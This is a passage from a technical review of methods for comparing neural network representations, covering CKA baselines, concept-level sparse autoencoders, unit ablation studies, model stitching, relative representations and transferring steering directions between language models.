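|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both scores. Even without training, a network tends to turn similar inputs into similar vectors. Two untrained networks given the same 800 problems can therefore arrange them in much the same way, for example by length or format.

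Shuffling can't separate learned similarity from similarity that existed before training. With 800 problems and k = 5, the neighbour score after shuffling would average 0.006, so the untrained models' 0.592 would easily pass Gröger and colleagues' test. Comparison with shuffled data shows whether two layers are related at all, while comparison with untrained models shows how much of that relation exists before any learning. Gröger and colleagues mention a third correction, from earlier work, that uses regression to remove the effect of similarity among the inputs themselves. Attributing convergence to training requires at least one of the untrained baseline and the regression correction.

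The untrained baseline is less of a problem for unit matching, since Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between untrained models. Random networks can preserve the arrangement of inputs without having any units in common.

Usama and Chang describe the agreement that remains after training as a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics, but the scores don't establish this. Training may have replaced agreement based on length and format with agreement based on meaning, and a single score for each stage wouldn't show the change. Scoring each trained model against the untrained version of the other would help, because agreement left over from the architecture should appear there too.

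Their other main result is that the models' representations were more similar on harder problems. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. The pattern also appeared with neighbour scores and when they added two models of about 70 billion parameters. If models converge because they represent reality correctly, one would expect more similarity on the problems that more models solved.

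The result varies by subject. The gap was 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions but only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics the gap was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few correct methods exist for arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the data. These figures aren't directly comparable with the untrained models' 0.864. Trained models scored 0.612 in that comparison and well over 0.8 in this one, so the two must average over different layers or inputs.

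Agreement also depended on depth. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer from which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A probe fitted to one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but solve them differently. The evidence for similar encoding is stronger, because a probe this weak may have missed whatever the models use to solve problems.

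Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object more generally to treating these scores as evidence about reality. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs for dogs and also for horses in bad light, its correlations alone don't show whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. The same ambiguity remains when two models share the state. Landau and Keren argue that what the state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which similarity scores don't measure.

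### From layers back to concepts

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, try to connect the two kinds of comparison. They start from the fact that CKA and similar scores don't identify which features two models share. Then they separate two properties that researchers often call by the same name, "alignment". Translation means that a code computed from one model can rebuild the other model's activations. Concept consistency means that both models give the same input the same code. If model i has encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ, and hᵢ and hⱼ are two models' activations for one input, the corresponding losses are

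translation: ‖Dⱼ(Eᵢ(hᵢ)) − hⱼ‖²

concept consistency: ‖Eᵢ(hᵢ) − Eⱼ(hⱼ)‖²

Each property would guarantee the other if reconstruction were perfect and different codes always decoded to different activations. The second condition fails when a dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions, unless the codes are sparse enough. To check whether they are, Dhimoila and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different combinations of losses on the same three types of vision model that Thasarathan and colleagues used (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT). Their benchmark scores the two properties separately.

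| Training | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| With translation loss | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| With concept consistency loss | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| With both losses | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, joint code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, one model's code alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Neither property guaranteed the other. The last two rows also confirm the previous section's worry that crosscoder features look consistent when the code combines all the models but lose that consistency when each encoder works alone.

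A third approach matches only the overall distribution of codes and activations, without knowing which inputs correspond. When it was used for both properties at once, it did no better than plain reconstruction on concept consistency. Adding matched inputs for 1% of the data raised the translation score to 0.732, practically the same as with both losses and every input matched. It also raised concept consistency to 0.795, compared with 0.619 for the fully matched version. Dhimoila and colleagues call the version with 1% matched inputs the Coupled SAE.

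The same researchers designed both the benchmark and the method that does best on it, so the human test is a useful check. People saw images that strongly activated a feature in one model and chose which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in another. Their odds of choosing correctly for features with good alignment scores were 2.75 times the odds for features from autoencoders trained without alignment, and 1.5 times the odds for poorly scoring features from the aligned autoencoders.

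The framework still can't show whether models converge on their own, because it assumes a version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which independently trained models recover the same concepts, and then trains their dictionaries to agree. In the row without alignment losses, concept consistency was zero. That is expected even for models with identical concepts, because separately trained dictionaries number their features differently. Matching the features before computing the score would give a fairer measure of how much the models already had in common.

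## Whether matched representations do the same work

Neither similarity scores nor a unit's label can show how the rest of a network uses a representation. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, labelled the units of a VGG-16 network trained to recognize scenes and found that unit 150 detects airplanes. The label was also accurate on new data, where a cut-off on the unit's activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. But the network's classification of a photograph as a runway might still not depend on unit 150.

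Two units with the same activations can affect the output differently, because a unit's activation depends on the layers below it and its effect depends on the weights above it. Suppose units u₁ and u₂ are both 1 when a photograph contains an airplane and 0 otherwise, and the network's score for "runway" is 3u₁ + 0u₂. The two units have a correlation of 1 and would get the same label, yet setting u₂ to zero doesn't change the score. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output.

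### Removing units from a scene classifier

The simplest intervention is ablation, which usually means forcing a unit's output to zero for every input. Bau and colleagues did this to the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, without retraining. For each scene class, they measured how well the network could still tell that class from all the others, a test on which guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for ski resorts, along with accuracy on the full task of choosing among 365 classes.

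| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

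Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on training images, then repeated the measurement on separate images, so the large drops aren't an artefact of the selection. However, because they chose units for their effect and looked at the labels afterwards, the experiment shows only that the units a class depends on tend to have sensible labels, not that a sensible label is enough to predict a unit's effect. Testing every unit labelled "snow" might reveal several whose removal hardly matters.

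### Removing trees from a generator

Bau and colleagues studied an image generator that produces pictures of churches. They ranked the units of one layer by how well their activations overlapped with trees in the finished pictures, then removed the top 20. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

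Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to generating trees. In a model that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some pictures had large windows when the unit was inactive.

The researchers also set 20 "door" units to high values at chosen positions. New doors appeared on buildings, in a suitable size and style, but almost never in trees or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activations of other units, so a unit with the same label in another network might have a different effect.

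### Selective units that hardly matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The score is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

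Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by the rise in the network's loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. They warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

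In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argue that the two sets of findings are compatible. When they removed a bed detector from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A large loss in one class barely changes overall accuracy, because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

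For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. More selective units tended to have a larger maximum effect on a single class. Taking the largest change across 365 classes would exaggerate any unit's effect, but Zhou and colleagues applied the same measure to random directions in the layer and found smaller drops.

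Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result because, with only ten classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by a noticeable 2.3 points. Batch normalization may partly explain the result, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and Zhou and colleagues found that it leaves less class-specific information in individual units.

Class selectivity also differs from concept detection. A snow detector may help to recognize ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it can detect snow very well without favouring any one class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features of this kind. Their measurements don't conflict with those of Bau and colleagues, but Morcos and colleagues' warning goes further than their measurements support.

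### Networks without selective units

Ablation can miss a unit's role when another unit does the same work. If a network recognizes a dog whenever either of two units is active, removing one has no effect, but removing both would stop it from recognizing dogs. The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. In the networks Morcos and colleagues tested, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

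Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also point out that ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To find out, they added the average selectivity S to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − αS

A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive one encourages them. Discouraging selective units raised a ResNet18's accuracy by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell to 40% of the usual level, and lost about 2% when selectivity fell almost to zero. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy. Discouraging selectivity in units also lowered the highest selectivity available along any set of directions, so the selectivity hadn't just moved to directions between the units.

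A network can therefore rely on its bed detector even though another network does the same task about as well without one. In that case, a search that finds no matching unit in the second network would be correct, and a better matching method would not change the result.

The relationship between a unit's label and its effect does seem to carry over between networks. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets on scenes, each from different random weights. Using units from three of them, they fitted a classifier that takes a unit's IoU with every Broden concept and predicts which scene class removing the unit will harm most. The classifier was right for 38.7% of units from the other two networks. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, though always naming the most frequently harmed class would do somewhat better. This is good evidence for reusing labels across seeds,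 and the result doesn't depend on the networks having matching units.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whole layers. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only a small connector T between them:

output = B_upper( T( A_lower(x) ) ), with T(a) = Ma + b

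The connector applies the same matrix M and vector b at every position of the feature map. Between two layers of 256 channels, it has 65,792 trainable parameters, far fewer than the millions in the rest of the network. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the upper layers could learn to use the copied layers.

Lenc and Vedaldi took the upper layers from an AlexNet with 57% accuracy on ImageNet and the lower layers from three similar networks. They trained the connector to classify ImageNet photographs.

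| Position of the connector | Lower layers trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After conv1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| After conv2 | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| After conv3 | 54% | 50% | 53% |
| After conv4 | 54% | 46% | 51% |
| After conv5 | 50% | 35% | 48% |

Joining the networks directly gave an accuracy below 1%, as expected, because each network has its channels in a different order. With a connector, the first two layers were almost interchangeable. Using the fifth layer of the Places network lowered accuracy by 22 points, so its activations had either lost information that the ImageNet classifier needs or held it in a form that an affine map couldn't convert.

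In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers. For pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed, the penalty on CIFAR-10 was at most 3 percentage points at any layer. The networks were ResNets of several sizes, a simple convolutional network and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, the penalty was at most 5 points when they stitched ResNet-50s trained without labels to one trained with labels.

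CKA between a network trained with labels on CIFAR-10 and another trained without them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. The two measures can disagree because a connector can discard information the upper layers don't use. For example, if you append 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector in a layer, its CKA with other layers falls, but a connector can give those numbers zero weight.

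Unlike CKA, stitching can also give different results depending on which network supplies the lower layers. Bansal and colleagues trained one network on 25,000 images and another on 10,000, and found that replacing the second network's lower layers with those of the first improved its accuracy.

### Compatibility created by the connector

The connector is trained on the task, so it may create the compatibility it is supposed to detect. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by taking the lower layers from an untrained network. The penalty was small in the early layers but large in the later ones, so a connector can't turn arbitrary activations into a good classifier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests the same control for measuring unwanted learning.

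But lower layers trained for classification already contain a lot of information about the class, and the connector may use only that information. Suppose the upper network normally receives two numbers. The first is 2 for dogs and −2 for cars, and the second measures colour. The lower network supplies a single number a, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cars. With the connector T(a) = (2a, 0), the stitched network classifies every photograph correctly, even though the lower network contains no information about colour.

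Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined a late layer of one small ResNet to a much earlier position in another and still got high accuracy. Layers so far apart should do different work, so the researchers suspected that the connector was producing activations unlike the ones the upper network normally receives.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, confirmed the suspicion. They trained detectors to recognize activations that a layer wouldn't normally produce. In most cases, the detectors separated the connector's output from ordinary activations almost perfectly, although the stitched networks classified images well. This sometimes happened even when they joined a layer to itself and started training from the ideal connector, one that copied its input.

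They also tested whether each score could identify the right layer, first within a network and then between networks with different seeds. Direct matching, their proposed remedy, uses no class labels and chooses T to minimize the distance between T(A_lower(x)) and network B's own activations for x.

| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet-18 | Different seeds, transformer |
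|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, connector trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Remaining distance, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The stitching score is a poor measure of similarity because it often fails to match a layer with itself. This failure may look worse than it is, since most stitched pairs had excellent accuracy and tiny differences could decide which layer ranked highest. The main problem is that the trained connector fails to distinguish layers, so a high score is weak evidence that two layers are similar.

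A low score is more useful than a high one. Balogh and Jelasity note that a connector trained on the task can still provide evidence that two layers are not similar. If even that connector can't make the layers work together, direct matching is unlikely to do better. Lenc and Vedaldi's 22-point loss is therefore more informative than their near-perfect results in the first two layers.

In the example with dogs and cars, direct matching would choose the same connector if colour were unrelated to class. Accuracy would still be perfect, but the remaining distance would show that the colour information was missing.

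In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took the objection to an extreme. They successfully stitched models trained on other tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. If each class has its own cluster, a connector can map each cluster to activations that the upper layers associate with the correct class.

### Inputs that one network can't tell apart

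Two networks can also agree on ordinary photographs while relying on different cues. If every car in the training set is red and every dog is brown, one network may learn to tell them apart by colour and the other by shape. A connector fitted to those photographs cannot reveal the difference.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a test for such cases. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust its pixels until its activations in the lower network almost match those of x. They call the result x′ an identically represented input. They fit the connector to these images, with the second network's response to x′ as the target, and evaluate the stitched network on ordinary images.

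If the lower network has learned only colour, x′ might be a shapeless red blob. The second network, which relies on shape, wouldn't recognise it as a car. The connector then learns to turn "red" into something other than "car", so the stitched network does badly on real cars. If both networks instead ignore the same differences between x and x′, the connector learns much the same map as it would from ordinary photographs.

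In their tests on ResNet-18s, this method separated networks that relied on different cues but that ordinary stitching had made look alike. It also found less similarity than earlier studies between standard networks and networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pixels. The test is demanding because x′ can look unlike anything in either network's training data, so two networks could do the same work on every photograph they are ever given and still fail it.

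*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends stitching beyond classification to models that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. The models had the same design but received their visual input from different encoders, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP. Several stitched pairs could still plan successfully. The connectors were small nonlinear networks, which can do more than an affine map, so the objection about learned compatibility is stronger here.

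### Relative representations

One way to avoid a trained connector is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs. Moschella and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name relative representations. Choose m anchor inputs a₁ to a_m, run them through each model, and replace the activation vector h(x) with a list of cosines:

r(x) = ( cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_m)) )

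In this example, the anchors are photographs of a dog and a car, and the new input is a photograph of a wolf. Model B's representation is model A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. Model C's representation is model A's with the first coordinate tripled.

| | Dog (anchor) | Car (anchor) | Wolf | Relative representation of the wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.80, 0.60) |
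| Model B | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Model C | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (2.4, 0.6) | (0.97, 0.24) |

A classifier trained on A's relative representations would work on B's without further training. Success would be good evidence that the two models arrange inputs the same way, because nothing has been fitted to align them. The classifier might fail on C's relative representations, although an affine connector could undo the stretch exactly.

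The method needs upper layers that have been trained on cosines, so it can't join two ordinary frozen networks as stitching does. The coordinates also no longer correspond to units. The first might measure similarity to a particular photograph of a dog, for example, and labels attached to channels in the original layer don't apply to it. If a layer has more dimensions than there are anchors, differences at right angles to all the anchors can be lost.

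### Moving a concept direction between language models

A more specific test is to add the direction for one concept to model A's activations, then convert that direction into model B's coordinates and add it to B's activations. If B's behaviour changes as A's did, the direction plays a similar role in both models.

A connector fitted to the two models' activations on the same texts can do the conversion. If T(h) = Mh + b, then adding a multiple αv of the direction v in model A changes the connector's output by

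T(h + αv) − T(h) = αMv

so the direction to add in model B is Mv, and the constant b has no effect. A direction used to read a concept needs a different conversion. A probe w gives the reading w · h, and for an invertible M the vector that gives the same reading in model B is M⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M applied to w. For a pure rotation, the two conversions agree. If M triples the first coordinate, however, the direction (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) for changing behaviour and (1/3, 1) for reading, and the cosine between these is only 0.6. A mapped direction can therefore fail because someone used the wrong formula.

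The reliability of M also depends on the texts used to fit it. If those texts contain no flattery, the activations may hardly vary along the flattery direction, and M will be unreliable there even if it predicts B's activations well on average.

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran this kind of test on Llama and Qwen, using a crosscoder's shared features in place of M. The flattery direction transferred, but the direction for the Chinese Communist Party's positions did not. That failure doesn't prove that Llama lacks the concept, since the shared features may not cover it.

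Steering can also succeed when the conversion is inaccurate. If the mapped direction has a cosine of 0.4 with B's own flattery direction, adding it at 2.5 times the strength moves the activations just as far along B's own direction, and the rest of the change may do little. A fair test would compare the mapped direction with B's own direction and with random directions, all of the same length. If Qwen flattered users in 10% of answers normally, 60% with its own direction and 50% with the mapped one, the mapped direction would have produced 80% of the increase. If a random direction also reached 50%, the result would be very little evidence that the mapping worked.

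### Testing one matched pair

None of these experiments establishes that two matched units do the same work. Dravid and colleagues found that removing matched neurons does more damage than removing unmatched ones, but each neuron in a pair could be important for a different reason. Successful stitching doesn't establish it either, because the connector can undo any rotation. Stitching would work just as well if none of the second network's individual units detected dogs. Moving a direction tests one concept, but the direction usually involves many units.

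A better approach would be to remove each unit from its own network and compare which classes lose accuracy. Similar losses would suggest that the units do similar work, though redundancy in either network could hide a real match.

One could also put one unit's signal in the other's place. Suppose a dog detector in network A, with activation a, has a correlation r with a dog detector in network B. The best linear replacement for B's activation is

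μ_B + r (σ_B / σ_A)(a − μ_A)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activations. With r = 0.75, the replacement misses 44% of the variance in B's unit (1 − 0.75²). If network B keeps its accuracy on dogs with the replacement but loses it when the unit is set to its mean, then A's unit can do that job, and the missing 44% isn't needed for it. The second condition is essential, because a unit that B doesn't use would pass with any replacement at all. Since the formula uses no class labels, it can't learn the task as a trained connector can.
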